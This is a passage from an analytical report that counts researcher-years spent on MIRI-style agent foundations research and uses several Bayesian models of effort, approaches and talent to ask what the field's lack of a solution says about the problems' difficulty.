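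The upper figure is almost certainly far too high, partly because the same people appear under several headings. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, are listed under both natural abstractions and corrigibility. The compilers called an agenda "an odd unit", since one researcher may work on several and one agenda may be larger than a team.

A list of names also exaggerates the number of full-time workers. The 2024 survey lists five names for Alex Altair's group, Dovetail Research, which tries to define ideas such as agency mathematically, but estimates only two full-time equivalents. It lists five names for work on boundaries, meaning the causal separation between an agent and its environment, but estimates only half a full-time equivalent.

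Publicly announced funding is also hard to reconcile with dozens of full-time staff, even though some grants were surely never announced and independent researchers often live on little. For 2023 and 2024, it came to $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda, $60,000 for Altair's group, and $55,000 for Tamsin Leake's proposal to have an AI system work out its own goal from a fully mathematical definition. Together the three agendas had at least six full-time equivalents, but their $238,000 would not have paid for one MIRI researcher for a year at Open Philanthropy's rates.

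The central estimates therefore stay near the bottom of the published ranges:

- Wentworth worked alone in 2020 and 2021 and with Lorell from 2022, which gives 7.0 researcher-years by mid-2024.
- Dovetail had one full-time equivalent in 2022 and 2023 and two in early 2024, which gives 3.0.
- Leake's organisation, Orthogonal, had one from 2023, and the work on boundaries had half of one, which together give 2.3.

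The most doubtful entry covers four other agendas in the 2024 survey: corrigibility, causal models of agents, hierarchical agency (how smaller agents can make up a larger one) and measuring how strongly a system optimises. The central estimate assumes two people worked on corrigibility and one on each of the others from 2022 onwards, which gives 12.5 researcher-years by mid-2024. Corrigibility clearly belongs in the middle count, because it was part of MIRI's original agenda. The other three concern the nature of agents, but a strict reader could exclude them as different problems. Removing all four would lower the middle count for mid-2024 to 97.

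The estimates could also be too low. In 2022 McAleese thought fewer than 50 people had worked on technical AI safety in 2016, but his 2025 figure for that year was over 100. A commenter suggested that each survey adds people who had already been active for years, so the true number today might be 50% to 100% higher than the latest estimate. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which supports the suggestion, but that part of the change came from switching to constant headcounts. If this report's estimates for outsiders are too low by the same proportion, the middle count for mid-2024 would be between 143 and 177.

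### Since the MIRI team closed

The 2024 survey put MIRI's Agent Foundations team in its "graveyard" of inactive groups, along with FHI, and noted that some of the people were continuing elsewhere. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives more detail about their later work. Demski was working on tiling agents, which are agents that keep their goals when they modify themselves or build successors. Garrabrant had co-written a paper on factored space models, which relate causes at different levels of detail. Sam Eisenstat had published a theory of concepts called condensation.

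These publications show that the three were active, but not that they worked full time. Demski had to look for grants after leaving. The central estimate is two full-time equivalents among the three, or 4.5 researcher-years from July 2024 to September 2026. The 2025 survey lists Eisenstat under both agent foundations and natural abstractions, so the count includes him here but not in Wentworth's group.

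In 2025 McAleese listed three active organisations under agent foundations: CORAL with two full-time equivalents, Dovetail with five and Orthogonal with one. His figure for Dovetail may be too high, because the group ran a fellowship that year and temporary fellows listed on a team page may not add up to five full-time jobs. The central estimate for Dovetail is 3.5, halfway between his five and the two full-time equivalents in the 2024 survey.

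The 2025 survey again estimates three full-time equivalents for the learning-theoretic agenda, whose funders now include two British government bodies, the research funder ARIA and the AI Security Institute, as well as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The survey also lists 1 to 10 people working on a newer agenda, High-Actuation Spaces. They aim to describe an AI system's goals in a way that would still apply if the underlying hardware and software changed completely. This agenda is counted here among the smaller theories of agency, whose combined total stays at five people a year.

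If these staffing levels lasted through September 2026, outsiders supplied 39 researcher-years in the 27 months after the team closed, or about 17 a year. The central estimate for MIRI itself never rose above 5.0 a year. Even without the doubtful group of five, more people appear to be working on agent foundations now than when MIRI led the field.

The table shows each group's central estimate in researcher-years, with the range in brackets.

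| Group | Years counted | To June 2024 | July 2024 to September 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI theorists | 2010–2021 | 12.0 (4.0–30.0) | 0 | Assumed share of staff |
| Kosoy's group | 2015–2026 | 12.0 (6.0–16.0) | 6.8 (4.5–9.0) | Published estimates, reduced for early years |
| Other MIRI associates | 2012–2017 | 3.0 (1.2–7.5) | 0 | Assumed hours |
| Forum contributors | 2009–2026 | 8.2 (4.1–16.3) | 0.7 (0.3–1.4) | Assumed hours |
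| Workshops and trainees | 2012–2026 | 7.0 (3.5–14.0) | 1.2 (0.6–2.3) | Assumed attendance |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 2020–2026 | 7.0 (4.5–12.0) | 4.5 (2.3–9.0) | Published range and names |
| Dovetail | 2022–2026 | 3.0 (1.5–12.5) | 7.9 (4.5–11.3) | Published estimates |
| Orthogonal and boundaries | 2023–2026 | 2.3 (1.1–4.5) | 2.3 (1.1–4.5) | Published estimates |
| Corrigibility and other theories of agency | 2022–2026 | 12.5 (2.5–30.0) | 11.3 (2.3–27.0) | Low end of published ranges |
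| Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat | 2024–2026 | 0 | 4.5 (2.3–6.8) | Published work |
| **Total outside MIRI** | | **67.0 (28.4–142.8)** | **39.2 (17.9–71.3)** | |

Nearly half of the total for mid-2024 comes from assumed hours, attendance or shares of staff time. A better record of FHI's work would make the total much less uncertain, because the estimate for FHI has one of the two widest ranges. Such a record is also more feasible for FHI staff than for forum members, because they had an employer that may have kept records.

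### Where academic work belongs

The wide count adds academic research in decision theory, logic, game theory and learning theory that bears on the problems. Its size depends almost entirely on how much of the research in those fields one considers relevant. Suppose, for illustration, that the four fields together have 2,000 academics who spend half their time on research. They would supply 1,000 researcher-years a year, or 21,500 between the start of 2003 and mid-2024. Counting 1% of this as relevant would add 215 researcher-years to the middle count, counting 5% would add 1,075, and counting 20% would add 4,300.

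Academics should be included partly because they have worked on some of the same questions, as Marcus Hutter did in his 2013 work on the probabilities of mathematical statements. Under agent foundations, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper by Cole Wyeth and Hutter on how a standard mathematical model of an ideal AI fails when the agent is part of its own world. If a university logician had accidentally solved one of MIRI's problems, everyone would have counted it as solved, so it seems odd to leave out the time logicians spent.

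Academic disagreement can also be evidence of difficulty. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over Newcomb's problem, in which a player chooses between prizes that a reliable predictor has already set out based on its forecast of the player's choice. The problem is closely related to the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. A count of researcher-years that starts with MIRI's staff leaves out decades in which able people thought about Newcomb's problem without reaching agreement.

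But most academics had different goals. A philosopher can argue about what a rational person should do in Newcomb's problem without explaining how a program could work it out. Learning theorists usually assume a clean separation between the agent and its environment, an assumption that work on embedded agency tries to do without. Counting the neighbouring fields in full would also make MIRI's questions look well staffed, when MIRI chose them partly because they were neglected.

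A total that includes academic effort should also include academic results. Researchers in the four fields have proved many theorems since 2003, and counting all the researcher-years but only MIRI's few results would make progress look far slower than it was.

General academic progress also fits differently into the rough model of effort spent, *E*, and effort needed, *D*. Martin Löb proved his theorem in the 1950s with no thought of AI. If he had not, someone at MIRI would have had to discover it before anyone could properly state the problem of trusting a successor. His work is therefore better seen as having lowered *D* than as part of *E*. If it belonged in *E*, there would be no good reason to start counting in 2003, or even in 1931, when Kurt Gödel published the theorem on which Löb built.

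For these reasons, the middle count best measures the effort people made to solve these problems as groundwork for alignment. The wide count suits someone who thinks academics were likely to solve them without meaning to, and its size depends on how likely that was.

Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University is one of a few borderline cases. It studies game theory for AI agents, including agents that can simulate or copy one another. This subject overlaps heavily with MIRI's, but the laboratory commented in the 2024 survey that its plan is "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI", so it belongs in the wide count. McAleese put the group at eight people since 2022, which would add 20 researcher-years to the middle count by mid-2024 but makes no visible difference to the wide count.

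The final table combines the three counts. The central wide estimate treats 5% of the illustrative academic total as relevant, with a range of 1% to 20%.

| Count | People included | Researcher-years to June 2024 | Researcher-years to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Researchers paid by MIRI | 43 (26–86) | 43 (26–86) |
| Middle | The narrow count plus outsiders working on the same problems for the same purpose | 110 (54–229) | 149 (72–300) |
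| Wide | The middle count plus relevant academic work since 2003 | 1,200 (270–4,500) | 1,300 (310–5,100) |

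## What failure after a given effort says about difficulty

Failure is evidence that a problem is hard only if researchers would have been more likely to succeed on an easier one. The strength of this evidence is measured by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of failure under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the old odds by this factor gives the new odds. Suppose a problem initially seems equally likely to be moderately hard or extremely hard. If researchers had a 50% chance of failing on a moderately hard problem and were certain to fail on an extremely hard one, the factor is 2, and their failure raises the probability that the problem is extremely hard from 50% to 67%.

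Nobody knows the real chances of failure in agent foundations, so any conclusion from the record depends on a model of how effort produces solutions. Most examples below use 100 researcher-years, which is close to the middle count for mid-2024. The calculations are this report's own unless otherwise credited.

### Difficulty of unknown scale

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how to choose between problems when nobody knows even roughly how hard they are. His examples included building an economically efficient fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. His model, like the rough one of *E* and *D*, treats *D* as a fixed threshold.

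Someone who is unsure even how many digits *D* has should spread their belief over a wide range. Cotton-Barratt suggested treating *D* as equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible value, *x*, and a highest, *y*. It is then as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 10,000 and 20,000. On a chart where each doubling takes up the same width, these beliefs form a flat box. The chance of success before spending *z* is the share of the box to the left of *z*:

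chance of success before *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Suppose *x* is 10 researcher-years and *y* is 100,000. The box covers four factors of ten, and 10 to 100 is one of them, so 100 researcher-years have a 25% chance of success. If that effort fails, and if researchers would have recognised a solution, *D* must be above 100, and the box now covers three factors of ten. Another 100 researcher-years would raise the total to 200 and have a log 2 / log 1,000, or 10%, chance of success.

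This failure is only weak evidence of great difficulty. The first 100 researcher-years were certain to fail if *D* is above 10,000. If *D* is below 10,000, it is equally likely to lie in any of three ranges, each spanning a factor of ten, and 100 researcher-years would have failed in two of them. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.5, which raises the probability that *D* is above 10,000 from 25% to 33%.

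The table shows how the results depend on the range someone starts with. The median is the value that *D* is equally likely to be above or below.

| Range thought plausible | Median *D* at the start | Chance of success within 100 | Median *D* after failure | Chance of success in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 320 | 30% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 320 | 40% | 3,200 | 10% |
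| 10 to 100,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 3,200 | 10% |
| 100 to 100,000 | 3,200 | 0% | 3,200 | 10% |
| 10 to 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 17% | 32,000 | 6% |

The three rows with an upper limit of 100,000 give the same results after failure. The lower limit affects how surprising the failure is, but afterwards only the upper limit matters, and 100 researcher-years of failure provide no evidence about it. Two people who agree about everything that happened at MIRI can therefore still disagree by a factor of 100 about the median difficulty. Errors in counting the effort matter much less. Over the whole range of the middle count, from 54 to 229, the chance of success in the box from 10 to 100,000 rises only from 18% to 34%.

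Cotton-Barratt offered the box as a rough approximation. It fails if part of the work is known to need a minimum amount of money or time. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the example of COVID vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because neither sum would pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Similarly, if any solution in agent foundations had to include 500 researcher-years of routine checking, the first 100 researcher-years were bound to fail, so their failure would be no evidence about the rest of the work.

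The same essay treats a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as ordinary tractability, which happens to match the 10% calculated above. For a problem ten times less tractable, even ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the resources, would give only about a 10% chance. The essay's author thought most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than that, including the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim in mathematics. For agent foundations, a thousand times the resources would mean about 100,000 researcher-years.

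The author allowed an exception for problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, such as teleportation. A commenter noted that Rob Bensinger of MIRI had similarly said the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. Anyone who agrees with Bensinger has a reason to put the chance of success in the next doubling of effort well below 10%. But that reason comes from the available ideas, and it would apply even if nobody had yet spent a year on the problem.

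### Difficulty without an upper limit

The upper limit of the box is arbitrary. One way to avoid choosing it is to use a Pareto distribution, whose tail gets thinner but never ends. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed using it to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress was needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Cotton-Barratt credited the model to them and applied it to problems in general.

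After *z* units of effort without success, the chance that one more small unit succeeds is *α*/*z*. A smaller *α* makes the tail thin more slowly, so very large difficulties are more likely. Each doubling of effort has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−*α*), however many doublings have already failed. In the box, the chance per doubling instead grows as effort approaches the upper limit.

| *α* | Chance that the next 100 researcher-years succeed | Median *D* after 100 have failed | Chance that *D* is above 5,000 |
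|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 400 | 14% |
| 0.15 | 10% | about 10,000 | 56% |

How likely the problem is to need thousands of researcher-years thus depends almost entirely on *α*. Cotton-Barratt saw no way to work out *α* by pure reasoning, but hoped to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems. A field's own record of failure is much less useful, because a single unsolved problem gives little information about the shape of a distribution.

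The curve also gives early success more probability than people might expect from its median. *New Paper*, MIRI's announcement of Fallenstein and Mennen's work, quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution should shift attention towards short-term strategies, compared with a less skewed distribution with the same median.

### If nobody can solve the problem

The box and the Pareto curve both imply that enough effort will succeed. In the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked how long one should expect to practise a Harry Potter levitation spell before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model should then give the chance of success assuming success is possible, and that one should multiply this by *p*, the probability that it is possible.

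Failure also lowers *p*. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that no number of researchers at today's level could solve agent foundations, and spreads the other 80% evenly on a log scale between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Failure after 100 researcher-years is certain if the task is impossible for them and has a 75% probability if it is possible. The Bayes factor is 1.33, so the 20% rises to 25%. If the task is possible, the next 100 researcher-years have about a 10% chance of success, so the overall chance is 75% of that, or about 7.5%.

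A much larger change of mind would require a much larger effort. Another commenter imagined an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible, and who would lower this to under 10% after a certain time without success. To get down to 10%, the engineer must have thought that, if a design was possible, there was a two-thirds chance of finding it in that time. In the box from 10 to 100,000, a two-thirds chance of success takes about 4,600 researcher-years.

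### A constant chance of success per researcher-year

Fallenstein and Mennen partly justified the Pareto curve by imagining a constant chance of success per unit of time whose size nobody knows. Fixing that chance at particular values shows more directly which levels of difficulty a given effort can rule out. If every researcher-year has the same chance of success, the probability of failure after *N* researcher-years is

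exp(−*aN*/*D*)

where exp(*t*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *t*. Here *a* is the researchers' ability, with 1 for a standard researcher. *D* is no longer a fixed threshold but an average, so standard researchers would need *D* researcher-years on average and would still have a 37% chance of failing after spending that many. The table gives the probability of failure for *a* = 1.

| Effort, *N* | *D* = 50 | *D* = 1,000 | *D* = 100,000 |
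|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.951 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.368 | 0.990 |

After 100 researcher-years, failure favours *D* = 1,000 over *D* = 50 by a factor of 6.7, but favours *D* = 100,000 over *D* = 1,000 by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who started with equal probabilities on the three values would end with 7% for 50, 44% for 1,000 and 49% for 100,000. They could fairly conclude that the problem isn't easy, but they'd have learned almost nothing about whether it is hard or enormously hard.

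It would take about 2,300 researcher-years of failure to favor *D* = 100,000 over *D* = 1,000 by a factor of 10. At the recent pace of roughly 17 a year, that is more than a century away. With 1,000 researcher-years, which is near the central wide count, the factor is 2.7. So someone who thinks academic logicians and decision theorists were likely to solve these problems in passing has somewhat better evidence of extreme difficulty than someone who counts only the researchers who were trying to solve them.

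*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, found the same pattern in the failure to build AGI. It treated each year from 1956, when AI research began, as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If someone at first gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the failures up to 2020 would shift those weights to 17% and 83%. With chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the weights would shift only to 49% and 51%.

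In its shorter summary of the report, Open Philanthropy concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was a reason not to put the chance of building it by 2036 above about 15%, but could not justify going below 5%. To reach 1%, someone would have to have believed before the work started that AGI was extremely difficult, or rely on other evidence, such as how far existing systems fell short. Similarly, someone who thinks agent foundations needs 100,000 researcher-years must be basing that belief mainly on something other than MIRI's failure.

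Davidson also tried starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. By 2020, this had grown to 21% for someone who put the first-year chance of success at 1 in 1,000, 29% for 1 in 100, and 67% for 1 in 10. He thought the last increase was implausibly large and took it as a reason to doubt such optimistic starting chances. Similarly, the sooner people expected MIRI to succeed, the more they should have moved towards thinking that the task is impossible. Anyone who always expected it to take a century has little reason to change their mind.

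### Ability and difficulty enter as one number

The probability of failure depends on *a* and *D* only through the ratio *a*/*D*. After 100 researcher-years, standard researchers working on a problem with *D* = 1,000 have failed with probability 0.905. The probability is the same for researchers a tenth as able working on a problem with *D* = 100, and for researchers ten times as able working on one with *D* = 10,000. The three probabilities are equal for any amount of effort, so the Bayes factor between any two of these explanations is 1.

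MIRI's failure therefore cannot show whether the problems are unusually hard or the researchers were not able enough. Hiring a hundred more people of the same ability and waiting another decade would not settle this either. At most, the longer record would give a better estimate of *D*/*a*, the average number of researcher-years that people like these would need. Separating difficulty from ability requires other evidence, such as how people of different ability do on the same problem, or how the same people do on a problem whose difficulty others have already established.

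The claim that human ability is insufficient amounts to setting *a* to zero or very close to it, which makes failure certain or nearly so. Standard researchers facing *D* = 100,000 would fail with probability 0.999, so the Bayes factor between the two hypotheses is about 1.001. A hundred researcher-years of failed work therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a problem is beyond human ability or would take a thousand people a century.

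### Problems that need several steps

If the chance of success is constant, the first researcher-year is as likely to produce the solution as the hundredth. That seems wrong for a field whose researchers had to invent their own questions. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post on Davidson's method, objected that a constant chance may be reasonable over short periods but not over the whole history of attempts at something.

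Davidson recognised the problem and remarked that AGI seems to have had a better chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957. He therefore also tried models in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, in any order or one after another. In those models, the chance of success starts very low and rises for decades before slowly falling.

To make the same change to the formula used here, suppose a solution needs five steps in sequence, each taking *D*/5 researcher-years on average. After 100 researcher-years, the probability of failure is 0.029 for *D* = 50, 0.9998 for *D* = 1,000 and almost exactly 1 for *D* = 100,000. Failure is now 34 times as likely for *D* = 1,000 as for *D* = 50, up from 6.7 times. It is only 1.0002 times as likely for *D* = 100,000 as for *D* = 1,000, down from 1.1 times. If the commenter is right, the record is stronger evidence that the problems are not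 easy, but even weaker evidence about how hard they are beyond that.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

The models so far treat all work on a problem as interchangeable, but researchers follow particular approaches, some of which may never work. In the 2014 comment thread, a reader asked Cotton-Barratt whether the mathematics of multi-armed bandits might apply. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the gambler must decide how long to try each one. Cotton-Barratt doubted that the mathematics fit, because a research problem is solved only once.

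Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, built a model of this kind for a problem that pays out once. The solver can work on existing approaches or pay a cost to think of a new one. Each approach is valid with some probability, *ν*, regardless of whether the others are. An invalid approach never yields a solution. A valid one yields it at a constant rate, *λ*, which is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The solver knows neither which approaches are valid nor whether the problem is easy. After effort *K* on one approach, the probability that it has not produced a solution is

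1 − *ν* + *ν* · exp(−*λK*)

With unlimited effort, the last term disappears and 1 − *ν* remains. If an approach has a 30% chance of being valid, even unlimited effort on it fails 70% of the time on an easy problem. The probability of failure on a hard problem cannot exceed 1, so the Bayes factor for "hard" cannot exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. If five independent approaches each have a 30% chance of being valid, the probability that all five are invalid is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, which raises the limit to about 5.9.

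Even these limits are too generous if a hard problem can still be solved. Suppose a valid approach takes an average of 20 researcher-years if the problem is easy and 1,000 if it is hard, and that *ν* is 0.3.

| Effort | Bayes factor for "hard" |
|---|---|
| 100 researcher-years on one approach | 1.38 |
| 1,000 on one approach | 1.16 |
| 5,000 on one approach | 1.00 |
| 20 on each of five approaches, 100 in total | 2.8 |
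| 100 on each of five approaches, 500 in total | 5.1 |

As work on a single approach continues to fail, the failure eventually becomes weaker evidence that the problem is hard. After 5,000 researcher-years, a valid approach would almost certainly have solved even a hard problem. If there is still no solution, researchers can conclude that the approach is invalid, and an invalid approach is equally likely to fail whether the problem is easy or hard. The Bayes factor stays close to its limit only if "hard" means nearly impossible.

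Failure can be better evidence of difficulty when the effort was spread across several approaches. In this example, 100 researcher-years divided among five approaches give a factor of 2.8, twice the factor for the same effort on one approach. A count of researcher-years is therefore incomplete without some idea of how many different approaches people tried.

How much failure tells us about difficulty also depends on how different the approaches were. Suppose all five are valid only if a shared assumption is true, the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each approach has a 60% chance of being valid if it is. Each approach still has a 30% chance of being valid, but the probability that all five are invalid rises from 0.168 to 0.505, and the limit on the Bayes factor falls from 5.9 to 2.0. Agent foundations may be in this position. Its agendas use different mathematics, but most assume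 that a useful mathematical theory of agents exists, which some critics doubt.

Wu also considered a broader meaning of difficulty, in which each approach has its own rate of success and nobody knows how good approaches tend to be. A problem may be hard because few approaches work. If 3% of approaches are valid for a hard problem and 30% for an easy one, endless failure on one approach favors the problem being hard by a factor of 0.97/0.7, or 1.39, and endless failure on five favors it by a factor of 5.1. These factors do not shrink with further work, because the solver is learning how rare valid approaches are.

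### Why Wu's solver returns to old approaches

If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best strategy is to work on each approach up to a fixed amount of effort, then drop it for good. Wu proved that when the difficulty is unknown, the best strategy involves returning to earlier approaches. The solver works on one approach for a while, then gives a second the same amount of effort. If neither succeeds, the solver works on both together for some time before looking for a third.

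When one approach to a problem fails, the approach may well have been a bad idea. If a second approach fails too, the problem itself looks harder, and even a valid approach to a hard problem could easily have produced nothing yet. The second failure therefore makes it less likely that the first approach was a bad idea.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem. The best strategy is to work on the first approach until time 1.06, on the second until 2.12, on both until 2.25, and then to start a third. If the solver has no success, the probability that the first approach is valid falls from 75% to 41% during the work on it, then recovers to 43% during the work on the second. Over the same two periods, the probability that the problem is hard rises from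 50% to 60% and then to 69%.

The recovery is small, and it doesn't mean that the old approach is likely to succeed soon. The problem looks harder, so the expected rate of success on the old approach has gone down. Returning to it is worthwhile because a new approach has also become less attractive, and the solver would have to spend resources to find one.

When researchers set an approach aside, that is weak evidence that it cannot work. Similarly, a field that moves through several research agendas may be dividing its time sensibly. In 2025, Abram Demski returned to tiling agents, one of MIRI's oldest problems, though people can have many reasons for taking up old work.

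Wu's solver also behaves differently depending on whether a hard problem is slow to solve or impossible. If it is slow, the solver never stops looking for new approaches. Long failure on the existing approaches eventually suggests that they are all invalid, so the estimate of difficulty moves back towards its starting point and a new approach becomes worth trying. If a hard problem is impossible, the solver eventually stops looking for new approaches. Even a slight chance that a hard problem is solvable therefore changes the best long-run strategy, although no realistic amount of failure could show whether that chance exists.

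Impatience can also end the search. Wu's solver values success less the later it comes, and won't start looking for an approach if the expected value, after that discount, is too low to justify the effort. MIRI's leaders gave a similar reason when they parted with their theorists.

### Partial progress

The main objection to all these models is that researchers know more than whether they have completely solved the problem. In the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt agreed that a simple division into success and failure "is not always a good model". His essay already allowed for more informative evidence. Even someone who has no idea how hard fusion is can be almost certain that spending another $100 on it today will not solve it today, because the remaining obstacles are visible. Knowing the rate of progress would narrow the estimate further.

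Commenters on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* discussed a high-school student who has worked on a mathematics problem for 100 hours without success. One thought the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since some trick might turn up. Another thought a lower figure was reasonable if the student had tried every available tool and could not learn new ones. They disagreed about what the student had left to try, which can't be determined from the hours alone.

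The second commenter made a similar argument about AI alignment as a whole. Twenty researchers working 20 hours a week for five years would have spent 100,000 hours, or about 50 researcher-years, without agreeing on a solution. The commenter guessed that a question far ahead of its time, such as developing machine-learning theory before computers existed, might take 100,000 hours or more. On that scale, failure after 100,000 hours would not be surprising. But the commenter also noted that people had made progress and had needed to build a new field to do so, which a total of hours does not show.

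The five-step version of the constant-rate model shows how much such information could matter. The table compares *D* = 1,000 with *D* = 100,000 after 100 researcher-years, assuming the steps are equally hard and researchers know when they have finished one.

| Observation | Probability if *D* = 1,000 | Probability if *D* = 100,000 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complete solution | 0.9998 | almost 1 | 1.0002 in favour of 100,000 |
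| No step finished | 0.61 | 0.995 | 1.6 in favour of 100,000 |
| Exactly one step finished | 0.30 | 0.005 | 61 in favour of 1,000 |

The lack of a complete solution is almost worthless as evidence of how hard the problems are. Failure to finish even one step is only moderate evidence that they are extremely difficult, whereas finishing a single step is strong evidence that they are not. Someone who knew only that the field had failed could therefore reach a very different conclusion from someone who knew how far it had got.

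These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are equally hard. Cotton-Barratt warned that one part of a question may account for nearly all its difficulty. Suppose four of the steps take 10 researcher-years each and the last takes almost all the remaining work. After 100 researcher-years, people would probably have finished those four whether *D* was 1,000 or 100,000. Seeing four of the five steps finished would then give a Bayes factor of about 1.06 in favour of the harder case. Impressive early results are therefore compatible with a very hard problem if researchers begin with the parts they know how to do.

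A negative result, such as Sawin and Demski's 2013 theorem, can show that an approach is invalid. In Wu's basic model, such a proof cancels the evidence of difficulty from failed work on that approach, because an invalid approach would have failed however easy the problem was. In the earlier example of 100 researcher-years on one approach, the factor would drop from 1.38 to 1. But if a problem is hard because few approaches are valid, the proof is evidence of difficulty. If 3% of approaches to a hard problem are valid and 30% of approaches to an easy one, the proof gives a factor of 1.39.

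Researchers may also wrongly believe they have finished a step, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect in alignment. If researchers who have finished no steps have a 30% chance of believing they have finished one, a report of a single finished step favours *D* = 1,000 by a factor of only about 1.6, compared with 61 for a reliable report. A computer-checked proof can remove doubt about whether a theorem is true, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is a step towards a solution.

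## What a few dozen researchers can show about ability

If solving agent foundations takes a rare talent, the number of people who tried matters. Forty people working for one year and one person working for forty both supply forty researcher-years, but the group of forty is far more likely to include someone exceptional. Testing the claim that human ability is insufficient therefore requires counting people as well as researcher-years.

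### Who did the work

MIRI's records list ten paid staff researchers who worked on agent foundations, along with an assistant research fellow, Ryan Carey, and a few interns. Perhaps 20 to 40 more people worked on it outside the institute, depending on how many hours of work are required to be counted. They were associates, Oxford theorists, forum members and members of independent groups. The table covers the eight staff researchers MIRI introduced in its 2014, 2015 and 2017 hiring announcements.

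| Researcher | Background MIRI announced | Joined | Time on the research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | Four MIRI workshops | March 2014 | At least 2.5 years |
| Nate Soares | MIRI's course list and a workshop | March 2014 | About 14 months, then executive director |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Mathematics PhD, Berkeley | March 2015 | Under 2.5 years |
| Jessica Taylor | Computer science master's, Stanford | August 2015 | Under 2 years |
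| Andrew Critch | Mathematics PhD, Berkeley | September 2015 | Under 2 years before going on leave |
| Scott Garrabrant | Mathematics PhD, UCLA | Late 2015 | About 8.5 years |
| Sam Eisenstat | Pure mathematics at Waterloo, with research in logic | April 2017 | Possibly 7 years |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Mathematics degree, Stanford; two Putnam honourable mentions | April 2017 | End date unknown |

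The Putnam Competition is a mathematics contest for university students that MIRI (2017) called the most highly regarded in the world. According to MIRI, Mihály Bárász had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Bárász put off joining the staff, but he contributed at early workshops and was lead author of a paper on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. These people were clearly able, though MIRI chose which facts to announce, in one case during a fundraiser.

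Several of them did not work on agent foundations for long. LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch had been on the staff for only 10 to 16 months when MIRI published its machine-learning agenda, which they then pursued. Garrabrant and Abram Demski stayed until the team closed, and between 2018 and 2023 those two alone supplied about 12 of the 43 researcher-years in the narrow count. (The central estimate for 2017 leaves out Eisenstat and Herreshoff, who would raise the 43 by at most 1.5.)

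The software engineers whom MIRI hired later, such as Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, did little to enlarge this group.

### If the researchers were a random sample

Suppose a fraction *p* of mathematicians could solve the problems, and *n* of them are picked at random. The probability that the group includes at least one who could is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share who could solve the problems | 2 people | 6 people | 10 people | 30 people |
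|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 30 | 7% | 18% | 29% | 64% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 26% | 40% | 79% |

If one mathematician in 1,000 has the ability to solve a problem, a random group of 30 will include no such person 97% of the time, compared with 100% of the time if nobody has the ability. The Bayes factor between these hypotheses is 1.03, so the failure of 30 people barely helps distinguish a problem that thousands of living mathematicians could solve from one that is beyond human ability. If the rate is one in 1,000, a group would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including one such person.

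The failure is better evidence against the idea that suitable people are common. If one person in 30 could solve the problems, a group of 30 would include no such person 36% of the time. The failure therefore favours the hypothesis that nobody has the ability over the hypothesis that one in 30 does, by a factor of 2.8.

But even this assumes that a capable person would certainly have succeeded. Someone who could solve the problems in ten years may leave after two. If each capable person had a 30% chance of finishing in the time available, the chance that at least one of 30 people would solve the problems would drop from 64% to 26%.

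### Recruiting for talent and for agreement

MIRI selected for talent, which should raise these figures. The best evidence on how much is *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), which followed the careers of 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics department.

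If the same ratio held for agent foundations, and one in 1,000 graduates of those departments could solve the problems, then one gold medallist in 20 could. A team of 30 gold medallists would have a 79% chance of including someone who could solve them, but MIRI had no such team. A team of one gold medallist and 29 of the graduates would have about an 8% chance, up from 3% without the medallist.

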